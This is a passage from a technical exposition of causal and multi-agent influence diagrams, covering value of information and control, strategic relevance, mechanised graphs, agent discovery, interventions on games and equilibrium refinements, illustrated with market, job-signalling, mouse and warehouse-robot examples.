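| Bad market, low price | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bad market, high price | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Good market, low price | 5, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Good market, high price | 4, 5 | 7, 2 |

If the two markets are equally likely and neither firm knows which it faces, the leader expects 3.5 from either price, and the follower sets the opposite price. Suppose the leader orders a market study, and the follower knows about the study but not its result. If the follower kept its old policy, the leader would set a high price in a bad market and a low price in a good one. It would get 3 or 6, an average of 4.5, so the study appears to be worth 1.

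But if the leader's price reveals the market, the follower does better by copying it. A leader who expects copying can exploit it by reversing its prices, which gives the follower a reason to stop copying, and so on. Ponssard shows that equilibrium requires randomisation. The leader sets the low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one, so its price reveals only part of what it knows. The study is then worth 6/11, or about 0.55.

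The shortcut gives the right sign here but nearly doubles the value. The sign is reliable because the firms' payoffs always add up to 6 in a bad market and 9 in a good one, so one firm can gain only at the other's expense. Dreef and Borm proved that in two-player games of pure conflict, knowing the outcome of a chance event never hurts a player, even if the opponent is aware that the player knows it. In the card game, the payoffs add up to 4 if the guesses match and 6 if they differ, so both players can lose at the same time.

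### An entry game

In the card game, the graphical test correctly found that seeing the card could matter. It can also rule out an effect that exists.

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent already serves. If the entrant enters, both firms get 1. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. The incumbent also chooses an advertising budget, which for simplicity doesn't affect either payoff.

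Without a tax, the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 1. If the government announces a tax of 2 on entry, entering would give the entrant −1, so it stays out and the incumbent gets 2. The tax is worth 1 to the incumbent, which would have reason to lobby for it.

Let T be the tax, D the entrant's decision, and U₁ and U₂ the utilities of the entrant and the incumbent. The relevant part of the diagram is

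T → U₁ ← D → U₂.

The only arrow out of T leads to U₁, and no arrow leaves U₁, so there is no directed path from T to U₂. By the test, T therefore has no value of control for the incumbent. A calculation with the entrant's policy held fixed gives the same result. If the entrant always enters, the tax lowers the entrant's payoff from 1 to −1 and leaves the incumbent's at 1.

This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem for value of control, which assumes a fixed environment. Here the tax affects the incumbent by changing the entrant's decision rule from always entering to never entering, and the diagram has no arrow for that effect.

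### Kinds of error

In the card game, player 1 would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to avoid seeing the card, provided that player 2 could verify the refusal. An analyst who relied on the shortcut would predict the opposite, that player 1 will try to see it. When a rival adapts, a positive result on the graph is therefore compatible even with an incentive to stay ignorant.

In the entry game, the single-agent tests miss an influence. This is a more serious failure, because negative results are the reliable ones when the environment is fixed. An analyst who concluded from the diagram that the incumbent had no stake in the tax would be wrong, and a better estimate of the entrant's past behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

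Another error is to assume that there is a single equilibrium value. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a game may have several equilibria, with different payoffs, both before and after a change. The measured effect of the change then depends on which pair of equilibria the analyst compares.

In a standard model, two manufacturers choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, instead sees the other's output before choosing, the leader produces 6, the follower's best reply is 3, the price is 3, and the follower earns 9. Being able to see the leader's output therefore lowers the follower's profit by 7. The shortcut would hold the leader's output at 4, which the follower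 already expected, so it would value the observation at 0.

That loss of 7 assumes subgame perfect equilibrium. Plain Nash equilibrium also allows the follower to plan to produce 4 whatever the leader produces. The leader then does best by producing 4 too, and the follower still earns 16, so it loses nothing by observing the leader's output. The follower's plan is an empty threat, since it wouldn't want to produce 4 if the leader produced 6.

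The job market game has the same ambiguity. In one equilibrium nobody attends university and the firm hires everyone, so the worker expects a payoff of 5. In another everyone attends and the firm would reject anyone without a degree, so the worker expects 3.5. If the university closes and everyone knows it, the firm can no longer learn anything about temperament. It does better on average by hiring (0.5) than by rejecting (−0.5), so it hires and the worker gets 5.

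The worker gains nothing from the closure if the players started in the first of these equilibria, and gains 1.5 if they started in the other. The shortcut gives a loss of 3.5 when applied to the equilibrium in which everyone attends, because it keeps the firm's old rule, which would reject every applicant.

### Adding the change to the diagram

A defender of the shortcut can reply that the diagram of the entry game was incomplete. The entrant knows the tax before deciding, so the tax should be an observed variable with an information link T → D. The analyst then gives the entrant a table that depends on T: enter if there is no tax, and stay out if the tax is 2. The diagram now contains the path T → D → U₂, so the test allows value of control, and the calculation gives the correct gain of 1.

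This repairs the example, and it is a reasonable way to model a tax that varies. But to fill in the table, the analyst needs to know how the entrant would respond to a tax. If the government has never taxed entry, past behaviour doesn't show this, and the analyst has to solve the entrant's decision problem. That is easy here because the entrant's best choice doesn't depend on the incumbent.

The analyst also has to decide in advance which features of the game need a link to the entrant's decision. A subsidy, a change in the entrant's costs or a new use for its money could change its policy, just as the tax does. The analyst therefore has to supply part of the answer that the test was meant to give. Adding a link from every variable would be safe, but the test would then rule out very little.

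The card game is harder to repair. One can add a variable for whether player 1 sees the card and let player 2 observe that variable. Player 2's table then contains two rules: contradict if player 1 hasn't seen the card, and copy if player 1 has. This gives the right payoffs of 3 and 2, and so the right value of −1.

However, it gives the wrong account of player 1's behaviour. If player 2 is certain to copy, player 1 gets 2 whatever the guess, so always saying red counts as an optimal policy and, by the single-agent definition, there is no response incentive on the card. But if player 1 always said red, player 2 would average 3 by contradicting instead of 2 by copying. In every Nash equilibrium of the game in which player 1 sees the card, player 1's guess depends on the card, because otherwise player 2 would stop copying.

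No fixed table for player 2 can express this, because player 2's rule responds to player 1's whole policy, not just to the guess player 2 hears. In games with several equilibria, there isn't even a unique table. Hammond and colleagues therefore use what they call mechanised graphs, which explicitly represent dependences between strategies as well as those between variables.

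## How one agent's strategy comes to depend on another's

Mechanised graphs build on strategic relevance, which Koller and Milch introduced together with the MAID. They wanted to solve large games in small steps, so they had to work out which other decision rules an agent needs to know before it can choose its own.

### Strategic relevance

A decision rule at a decision D is optimal if, with the rules at all other decisions held fixed, no other rule at D would give the agent who makes that decision a higher expected utility. D strategically relies on another decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D stop being optimal.

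In Koller and Milch's poisoned tree example, Alice decides whether to poison a tree. Her neighbour Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is sick and call a tree doctor. Poisoning the tree is less useful to Alice if Bob tends to call the doctor, so her decision relies on his. Bob's decision doesn't rely on Alice's, because once he knows that the tree is sick, its chance of survival doesn't depend on whether poison was the cause.

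The definition needs a further clause, because an optimal rule can include bad plans for situations that never arise. In the earlier example of two manufacturers, suppose the follower plans to produce 4 whatever the leader does. This is optimal if the leader produces 4, but not if the leader switches to 6, because the best reply to 6 is 3. Yet the follower doesn't need to know the leader's rule, because it will see the leader's output and can plan the best reply to each possible amount.

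The extra clause therefore lets us repair the old rule by changing what it prescribes for observations that had probability zero before the change at D′. D relies on D′ only if no such repair makes the rule optimal again. By this definition, the follower doesn't rely on the leader. (Hammond and colleagues print the clause with the probabilities from after the change, but it would then have no effect, because a repair confined to observations that never occur can't alter expected utility.)

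### A test on the graph

For each set of observations pa(D), the agent should choose the action d that maximises

Σ u × P(u | d, pa(D)),

where u is the agent's total utility from the variables downstream of D. The rule at D′ can therefore matter only by changing P(u | d, pa(D)). Koller and Milch's test for this, s-reachability, treats the rule at D′ as a variable:

1. Give D′ a new parent, whose values are the possible decision rules for D′.
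2. Find U_D, the utility variables downstream of D that belong to the agent who decides at D.
3. Check whether the new parent is d-connected to U_D given D and Pa(D).

If it is, D′ is s-reachable from D. Koller and Milch proved that the test is sound and complete for strategic relevance.

The results form a relevance graph, with one node for each decision rule and an arrow from each rule to the rules that rely on it. (Koller and Milch's 2001 paper and Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper draw these arrows the other way round.)

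In the job market game, call the worker's rule Π₁ and the firm's rule Π₂.

- **Does the worker rely on the firm?** Add Π₂ → D₂. The worker's utility is U₁, and the worker observes T. The path Π₂ → D₂ → U₁ is open, because we are conditioning only on D₁ and T. The answer is yes.
- **Does the firm rely on the worker?** Add Π₁ → D₁. The firm's utility is U₂, and the firm observes D₁. The chain Π₁ → D₁ → D₂ → U₂ is blocked at D₁. But D₁ is a collider on the path Π₁ → D₁ ← T → U₂, so observing it opens that path. The answer is again yes.

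The relevance graph is therefore a loop, Π₁ ⇄ Π₂.

The firm sees the degree, but because the path through T is open, it can't interpret the degree without knowing the worker's rule. If a graduate is hard-working with probability q, the firm expects 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2 from hiring and −q from rejecting, so hiring is better if q is above 1/3. The value of q is 1 if only hard workers attend university and 0 if only lazy ones do.

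A decision can rely on another decision, even one the agent can observe. Koller and Milch show this with a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet.

The guessing game in the previous section has a similar structure. If player 1 doesn't see the card, the only arrow into player 1's guess comes from player 1's rule. Player 2 hears the guess, which blocks every path from that rule, so player 2 doesn't rely on the rule. Adding an information link from the card to the guess makes the guess a collider, and player 2 then relies on player 1's rule, a dependence that no fixed table for player 2 could express.

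### Solving a game in order

If the relevance graph has no loops, we can find the rules one at a time. In the tree example, we first solve Bob's decision about the doctor, which relies on no other decision. Alice's decision about the patio relies only on Bob's, so it comes next. Her decision about the poison relies on both and comes last.

When decisions rely on each other in a loop, we have to solve them together. In Koller and Milch's road game, each landowner relies on the owner across the road and on the next owner to the south, but not on those to the north, whose buildings are already visible. Each pair of owners facing each other forms a loop. The algorithm solves the southernmost pair first and works north, so it never has to solve a game with more than two players.

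*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) also uses the relevance graph to choose an efficient order for removing information links that the agents can ignore.

### Mechanism variables

Decision rules depend on other parts of the game as well as on each other. In the entry game, a tax changed the entrant's rule by changing its payoffs. Hammond and colleagues therefore extended the relevance graph to cover every part of the game.

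Hammond and colleagues give each original variable in the MAID, which they call an object-level variable, one extra parent, its mechanism variable. For a decision D, this is Π_D, whose value is a whole decision rule. For a chance or utility variable V, it is Θ_V, whose value is a whole table of probabilities or payoffs. In the job market game, Θ_T is the probability that the worker is hard-working, and Θ_U₁ is the worker's payoff table. Π₂ consists of the probabilities of hiring a graduate and of hiring a non-graduate.

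A graph with just these additions is an independent mechanised graph. To complete the mechanised graph, we add arrows into each Π_D from the mechanism variables that the agent who makes decision D takes into account. No arrows lead into the parameter variables Θ_V, because the description of the game fixes their values.

In the entry game, the mechanised graph contains the path

Θ_T → Π_D → D → U₂,

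where T is now the tax, D the entrant's decision and U₂ the incumbent's utility. The ordinary diagram had no directed path from the tax to the incumbent. The mechanised graph has one even if the analyst doesn't add an information link from the tax to the entrant's decision.

### Rationality relations

The arrows into Π_D show what an agent takes into account. To describe how it chooses, Hammond and colleagues define a rationality relation r_D for each decision. Given the values of the mechanism variables with arrows into Π_D, r_D returns the set of decision rules the agent might choose. The set must contain at least one rule, and it contains several if the agent is indifferent between them.

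Under the best-response relation, an agent i who decides at D chooses a rule that maximises its expected utility, given all the other rules π₋D and the game's parameters θ:

π_D ∈ r_D(π₋D, θ) if and only if π_D ∈ arg max over π̂_D of E[Uⁱ; π̂_D, π₋D, θ].

Here Uⁱ is the sum of agent i's utility variables, and π̂_D ranges over all rules for D. A policy profile is a rational outcome if every rule in it satisfies its relation.

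If each agent makes only one decision, π_D is agent i's whole policy, and π₋D contains the policies of all the other agents. The relation then requires each agent's policy to be a best response to the others, so the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

When an agent makes several decisions, each of its decision rules can satisfy the best-response relation even though its policy as a whole isn't a best response. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. If both of its rules are to go left, changing either one alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so both satisfy the relation. But changing both raises its payoff to 2, so its policy isn't a best response.

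Other rationality relations can represent other kinds of behaviour, such as accepting any decision rule whose expected utility is within some margin of the best, or choosing at random. Hammond and colleagues also use rationality relations to define subgame perfect equilibrium.

### Which mechanisms matter for a best response

A mechanism variable M is relevant to Π_D if changing M alone can change the set of rules that r_D returns. Hammond and colleagues proved a graphical criterion for this under the best-response relation.

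The agent must have at least one utility variable downstream of D. Otherwise its choice at D makes no difference to it, and no mechanism is relevant. If it has one, M is relevant to Π_D if and only if at least one of these conditions holds in the independent mechanised graph:

- **Payoff condition:** M is d-connected to the agent's utility variables downstream of D, given D and Pa(D).
- **Observation condition:** M is d-connected to Pa(D), without conditioning on anything.

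The payoff condition extends the s-reachability test from decision rules to all mechanisms. The observation condition holds exactly when M's variable is an ancestor of D. This is because M has no parents in this graph, and a path with no observed nodes is open only if it has no colliders, so an open path from M must follow the arrows all the way.

To see why there are two conditions, we can write the part of expected utility that depends on D as

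Σ P(pa(D)) × π(d | pa(D)) × Σ u × P(u | d, pa(D)),

where the outer sum runs over all observations and actions. A mechanism can affect the best choice of π by changing P(u | d, pa(D)), which the payoff condition covers, or P(pa(D)), which the observation condition covers.

A change in P(pa(D)) alters the agent's set of best responses only if it makes an observation possible or impossible. The agent must choose the best action for any observation with positive probability, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. If the probability is zero, the agent can choose any action.

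Fox uses this fact to prove that the observation condition is complete. In his construction, a certain observation never occurs at first, so a rule that chooses a bad action after it is still a best response. Changing M gives the observation a positive probability, so the rule is no longer a best response.

### The arrows in the job market game

The game has five mechanism variables, and each of the two decision rules could depend on the other four. The table shows which conditions hold for each of the eight possible arrows.

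| Arrow from | Into the worker's rule Π₁ | Into the firm's rule Π₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Θ_T (temperament) | Observation | Payoff and observation |
| Θ_U₁ (worker's payoffs) | Payoff | Neither |
| Θ_U₂ (firm's payoffs) | Neither | Payoff |
| The other agent's rule | Payoff | Payoff and observation |

The arrows Θ_U₂ → Π₁ and Θ_U₁ → Π₂ drop out. If the worker knows the firm's rule, also knowing the firm's payoffs doesn't help the worker choose whether to attend university. The payoffs can still influence the worker indirectly, through Θ_U₂ → Π₂ → Π₁. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses the same six remaining arrows.

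S-relevance, which uses only the payoff condition, also excludes the edge Θ_T → Π₁. This is because the worker already knows their own temperament, so for a given firm's rule, the proportion of hard workers in the population doesn't change the worker's payoff from attending.

That proportion affects the worker's best responses only if it is 0 or 1, so a change from 20% to 80% makes no difference. Suppose the firm hires everyone. Either type of worker gets 5 by not attending, while a hard worker gets 4 by attending and a lazy worker gets 3. If both types exist, the only best response is never to attend. But if every worker is hard-working, "attend only if lazy" is also a best response, because the lazy case never arises.

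A change in the share of hard-working workers can change whether the firm should hire graduates. If everyone attends university, a degree carries no information, and the firm should hire graduates if more than a third of all workers are hard-working. It should therefore reject them if the share is 20% and hire them if it is 80%.

### Loops and the Nash condition

In the job market game, the Nash condition consists of two requirements:

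π₁ ∈ r₁(π₂, θ) and π₂ ∈ r₂(π₁, θ).

Each rule is an input to the other's relation, so the mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between Π₁ and Π₂. Because these arrows form a loop, we have to find values that satisfy all the relations at once, and there may be several solutions or none. In a causal graph without loops, we can compute the variables in order, starting with those that have no parents.

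In one of the equilibria that Fox lists, the worker's rule and the firm's rule are best responses to each other. Lazy workers never attend university, and hard workers attend with probability 1/2. The firm hires every graduate and hires non-graduates with probability 4/5.

- A third of non-graduates are hard-working, which is exactly the firm's threshold. The firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them, so it is willing to hire with probability 4/5.
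- A hard worker gets 4 by attending and 5 × 4/5 = 4 by not attending, so is willing to attend with probability 1/2. A lazy worker gets 3 by attending and 4 by not attending, and so stays away.

If the firm hired non-graduates slightly more often, hard workers would stop attending. If hard workers attended slightly more often, the firm would stop hiring non-graduates.

Dependence can be one-way. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives an example with two decision rules, only one of which relies on the other.

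The rationality relation can also affect whether there is a loop. For the two manufacturers, s-relevance gives a single arrow, from the follower's rule to the leader's. Best response adds an arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's, because the follower observes the leader's output. The equilibrium with the empty threat is one solution of this loop.

### Mechanisms that are not independent

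Causal models usually assume that one mechanism can change without the others and that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of altitude and temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law that relates temperature to altitude is the same everywhere.

An agent's decision rule breaks this assumption even without a rival, because the agent chooses the rule based on how the world works. In a loop, each agent's rule depends on the other's. If both agents know of a change and have time to adapt, we can't change the firm's rule and expect the worker's to stay the same, or the reverse.

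### Detecting agents by experiment

So far, the analyst has known which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues instead use the dependences between mechanisms to find the decisions. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

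In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were on the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse had learned this, it would do better to choose left. Its decision rule therefore depends on the mechanism that places the cheese. It also depends on the ice, since a mouse that usually slipped the wrong way should aim away from the cheese.

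The first step is to find the arrows among all the variables, both mechanism and object-level. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes.

The next step is to identify which variables the agent values for their own sake. Suppose the experimenter cuts the link from the mouse's position to its utility, so that its chance of getting the cheese is the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it valued its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse adapts directly to changes in that variable's mechanism, so it values getting the cheese for its own sake.

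Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter has cut W's effects on its children.
- V's mechanism stops responding if the experimenter cuts V's own effects on its children.

V counts as a decision and W as a utility variable if a terminal arrow connects them. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

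They proved that this procedure recovers the correct game graph. The proof assumes that the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every intervention and always break ties between equally good rules in the same way. It also assumes that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Under these assumptions, the procedure finds exactly the arrows given by s-reachability, so in the job market game it would not find the arrow from Θ_T to the worker's rule.

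### What the experiments require

This method needs data from interventions on every variable and every mechanism, not just recordings of normal behaviour, and the agents must have the chance to adapt.

To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the placement of the cheese in every trial and lets the mouse learn. Once the mouse's behaviour has settled, the experimenter estimates its new decision rule from many trials. An intervention on an object-level variable changes a single trial, too late for the mouse to adapt. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of variables, although Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods may be available. They expect the approach to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

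The results also depend on what counts as part of the system. A reinforcement learning policy frozen after training generally won't adapt to a change in its environment, so by this definition it isn't an agent. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. The same is true of a thermostat together with its designers.

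In two of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the assumptions fail and the method gives wrong answers. In one, a human and a robot share a utility variable, and the method treats them as a single agent. In the other, agent A's decision affects only B's utility, and B's decision affects A's utility. The method misclassifies A's decision and utility as chance variables. A could still benefit from its choice of decision rule if B adapts to it, but the assumptions exclude such strategic behaviour.

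### Correcting a diagram

Kenton and colleagues also used mechanism arrows to check earlier incentive analyses, including Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a content recommender for predicted clicks. This proposal can fail if the training data already reflect the recommender's influence. In that case, a change in how users respond to posts also changes the predictions. The mechanised graph then has an arrow between two non-decision mechanisms, and a path from the users' responses to the recommender's rule. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not this path exists. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the single-agent tests are reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

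Another example is a reinforcement learning system with two parts. A critic, whose objective is accuracy, estimates the reward from each possible action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent and has no directed path from the critic's decision through the state of the environment to the critic's utility. Under the single-agent test, the critic then has no instrumental control incentive on the state, even though the system as a whole is trying to influence it.

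The experiments would show that the actor's rule also adapts, so the correct diagram has two agents. The single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't apply to that diagram. Kenton and colleagues could recover the expected incentive by merging the actor and critic into one agent, but they wrote that analysing the two separately would require a concept that captures their joint influence.

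## Interventions, several equilibria and missing equilibria

A mechanised graph shows which decision rules could change when part of a game changes. Whether they do change also depends on whether the agents learn of the change in time to adapt, as in the earlier example of a worker forced to attend university.

Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intervention. Agents learn of a pre-policy intervention before they choose their policies, so to work out its effect, one changes the game and then finds the equilibria of the changed game. A post-policy intervention comes after agents have chosen, and their policies stay the same, so one finds the equilibria of the original game and then makes the change.

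In a mechanised causal game, a post-policy intervention sets an object-level variable, such as the worker's decision D₁. It can affect only variables downstream of D₁, which never include decision rules. A pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable, such as the worker's rule Π₁ or the share of hard workers Θ_T. It can change the other agents' rules, which must then be best responses to the new situation. If the intervention sets a decision rule, it cuts the arrows into that rule, because the agent no longer chooses it.

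The difference lies in what the agents know, not in the order of play. The worker moves before the firm in both cases.

### The equilibria of the job market game

Hammond and colleagues list three families of Nash equilibria for the job market game, in which half of all workers are hard-working.

| Family | Worker | Firm's response to graduates | Firm's response to non-graduates | Worker's expected payoff |
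|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | Never attends | Hires with any probability q | Always hires | 5 |
| Some attend | Attends half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Always hires | Hires with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everyone attends | Always attends | Always hires | Hires with any probability r up to 3/5 | 7/2 |

In the family where everyone attends, half of the graduates are hard-working, which is above the firm's threshold of one third, so the firm hires them. It never meets a non-graduate, so its choice of r doesn't affect its payoff.

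A worker who skipped university would expect a payoff of 5r. Attending gives a hard worker 4 and a lazy worker 3, so neither gains by skipping as long as 5r is at most 3, which gives the limit of 3/5 on r. The worker's expected payoff is the average of 4 and 3.

### Compulsory university and a lottery

Suppose someone forces the worker to attend university after both agents have chosen their policies. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so studying reduces the worker's payoff by 3/2 on average. If any workers attended before the intervention, the firm hires every graduate, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2.

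If nobody attended before the compulsion, the firm didn't expect to see any graduates, so the probability q that it hires them can take any value from 0 to 1. The worker's expected payoff is 5q − 3/2, which can therefore be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues list only the two endpoints. If the firm had known of the compulsion in advance, it would have hired graduates, and the worker's expected payoff could only have been 7/2.

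Suppose a lottery decides who goes to university. Every worker has a 1/2 chance of attending, whatever their temperament, and the firm knows this before choosing its policy. This is a pre-policy intervention on Π₁. A degree no longer carries any information about temperament, so the firm hires everyone. The worker gains 5 from the job and loses an average of 3/2 if they attend university, which happens half the time, so their expected utility is 17/4.

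If the organisers kept the lottery secret, the firm would stick to its old policy. The worker's expected payoff could then be anything from 7/4 to 17/4, depending on the original equilibrium.

Setting a variable and observing it also have different effects on which equilibria are possible. An outsider who sees a worker attend university can rule out the equilibria in which nobody attends, whereas forcing a worker to attend doesn't rule out any. After the observation, the worker's expected payoff is 4 if only some workers attend, because all graduates are then hard-working, and 7/2 if everyone attends.

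The contrast is sharper for the lottery, because its rule isn't part of any equilibrium of the original game. If an outsider learned that the worker had freely chosen that rule, no equilibrium would be consistent with that. If a lottery imposes the rule instead, the rule doesn't have to be a best response, so the question can be answered.

### Drawing conclusions from a set of answers

A game can have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a set containing a value for each equilibrium. Different ways of drawing a conclusion from this set can give different results.

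The announced lottery changes the worker's expected payoff by −3/4 if nobody attended before, by +1/4 if some did and by +3/4 if everyone did. The lottery therefore helps the worker starting from some equilibria but not from all of them. One can also report bounds on this change, which here are −3/4 and +3/4.

A claim that holds in every equilibrium is the most useful kind, because it doesn't depend on which equilibrium the agents play. For example, forcing the worker to attend after the policies are in place never helps the worker. It lowers the worker's utility by between 3/2 and 13/2 if nobody attended before and by 1/2 if some did, and it makes no difference if everyone did.

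An analyst with a view on which equilibria are likely can average over them using a prior, as Hammond and colleagues do with equal weights in an insurance example. With equal weights on the three families, the lottery gains the worker 1/12 on average, but the sign depends on the weights. Nothing in the game implies that the families should count equally, and two of them contain infinitely many equilibria while the third contains only one.

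Mishra and colleagues use a demanding test, under which a change to a game achieves a goal if the worst equilibrium after the change is at least as good as the best one before it. In their example, the goal is to raise the worker's chance of getting a job, and the change makes every worker hard-working. Before the change, the chance is 1 if everyone or nobody attends university and 17/20 if only some do. (They give 9/10 instead of 17/20, but 9/10 is the chance for a hard worker.) After the change, the chance is 1 in every equilibrium, so the change passes. Leaving the game unchanged fails the test, because the game's worst equilibrium is worse than its best.

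Passing this test doesn't mean the outcome is efficient. Even if every worker is hard-working, there are equilibria in which everyone goes to university to no purpose, because the firm would often reject anyone without a degree.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions combine an observation with an intervention. For example, we might observe that a worker didn't attend university and ask what their payoff would have been if someone had forced them to.

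The observation rules out the equilibria in which everyone attends. If only some workers attend, it raises the probability that this worker is lazy to 2/3, so the answer is 5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3. If nobody attends, the observation gives no information about temperament, and the answer is again 5q − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer, which is correct only for q = 1.

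If the agents would have known about the hypothetical change in advance, we also have to decide what we can infer about the hypothetical equilibrium from the actual one. The simplest method is to ignore the actual policies and solve the changed game from scratch, but this can discard useful information. If we can infer an agent's decision rule from the evidence, and the change couldn't have affected that rule, the agent would still have used it.

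Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible. It goes through the groups of mutually dependent rules in order and keeps a group if its set of best responses stays the same. They use the simpler method for most purposes, though.

### Subgame perfection

Another way to shrink the set of answers is to use a refinement, a stricter definition of equilibrium that removes implausible cases. Hammond and colleagues illustrate two refinements with a pair of warehouse robots.

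Robot 1 has an order to fulfil, which is worth 5 to it if it moves quickly and 2 if it moves slowly. Moving quickly breaks something with probability 1/3, and robot 1 loses 3 if that happens. Robot 2 sees robot 1's speed and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any damage, but half the time it obstructs robot 1, which then gets 0. Robot 2 gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair, and loses 1 if it patrols. The table shows the expected payoffs, with robot 1's first.

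| Robot 1 | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot 1 moves quickly and robot 2 patrols whatever robot 1 does. Robot 1 has no reason to slow down, because it would get 1 instead of 2. But robot 2's threat to patrol if robot 1 moves slowly is empty, because robot 2 would then get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling.

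Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, or separately solvable part of the game. In a MAID, a subgame is based on a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- If a variable's mechanism is relevant to any decision rule in the set, the variable is in the set too.
- If a directed path connects two variables in the set, every variable on the path is in the set.

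Each way of fixing the variables outside the set then gives a subgame. Relevance is usually tested by applying s-reachability to all mechanisms. Subgame perfection applies only to subgames that some policy profile could reach.

Robot 2's decision, its utility and the variable for breakage form such a set. Robot 1's rule isn't relevant to robot 2 because robot 2 can see what robot 1 does. There is one subgame in which robot 1 has moved quickly and another in which it has moved slowly. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot 2 must therefore patrol in the first and not patrol in the second. Robot 1 then gets a utility of 2 at either speed, so it can choose either or randomise.

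### More subgames than the game tree

A MAID can have more subgames than the corresponding game tree, as a variation on the job market game shows. Suppose the firm cares about workers' education but not their temperament. It gets 3 for hiring a graduate, 1 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting anyone. If it threatens to reject all non-graduates, everyone goes to university. The threat is not credible, because the firm gets more from hiring a non-graduate than from rejecting one.

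In a game tree, a subgame is a branch that contains every later move and doesn't separate positions that a player can't tell apart. The firm doesn't know whether an applicant is hard-working or lazy, and these two possibilities lie on different branches from the start. Any subgame with a decision by the firm therefore includes the whole tree. Subgame perfection requires nothing beyond Nash equilibrium here, so it doesn't rule out the empty threat.

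In the MAID, temperament has no arrow into the firm's utility, so it isn't relevant to the firm's decision. The firm's decision and utility form a subgame for each level of education. In the subgame for non-graduates, the firm gets 1 by hiring and 0 by rejecting, so its threat to reject them is not part of any subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID.

Hammond and colleagues proved that every subgame of a game tree has a counterpart in the equivalent MAID. The MAID can also have subgames that the tree lacks. Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is therefore subgame perfect in the tree, but one of the tree may not be subgame perfect in the MAID. The extra subgames also make equilibria faster to compute.

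### Trembling-hand perfection

Subgame perfection doesn't settle how fast robot 1 moves. Trembling-hand perfection does, by requiring policies to hold up when agents occasionally make mistakes.

In a perturbed game, every action must have at least a small positive probability after every observation. A policy profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games for some sequence of minimum probabilities that shrinks to zero.

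Suppose robot 2 makes the wrong choice with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one. Robot 1's expected payoff is then 2 + 2ε from moving quickly, because robot 2 sometimes fails to patrol, and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly, because robot 2 sometimes patrols when it shouldn't. Moving quickly is strictly better for any positive ε and ε′, so in the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, robot 1 moves quickly and robot 2 patrols only after a quick move.

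Trembling-hand perfection can also rule out equilibria in games where agents move at the same time and there are no smaller subgames. Hammond and colleagues (2021) describe two governments that each decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. Attacking gains nothing if the other side holds back, but reduces the damage if the other side attacks. In one equilibrium neither attacks, and in another both do. Even a tiny chance that the other side attacks by mistake makes attacking the better choice, so only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect.

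In the job market game, neither refinement removes any of the equilibria. The two agents' decision rules depend on each other, so the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection rules nothing out. Trembling-hand perfection allows any ratio of mistakes between hard and lazy workers. If nobody is supposed to attend university, the firm's best response to a graduate depends on which type is more likely to attend by mistake, so hiring graduates, rejecting them and randomising are all consistent with the refinement. The same reasoning applies to unexpected non-graduates if everyone is supposed to attend.

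Analysts can also assume that agents choose better actions more often but not always, as in quantal response equilibrium.

### When no equilibrium exists

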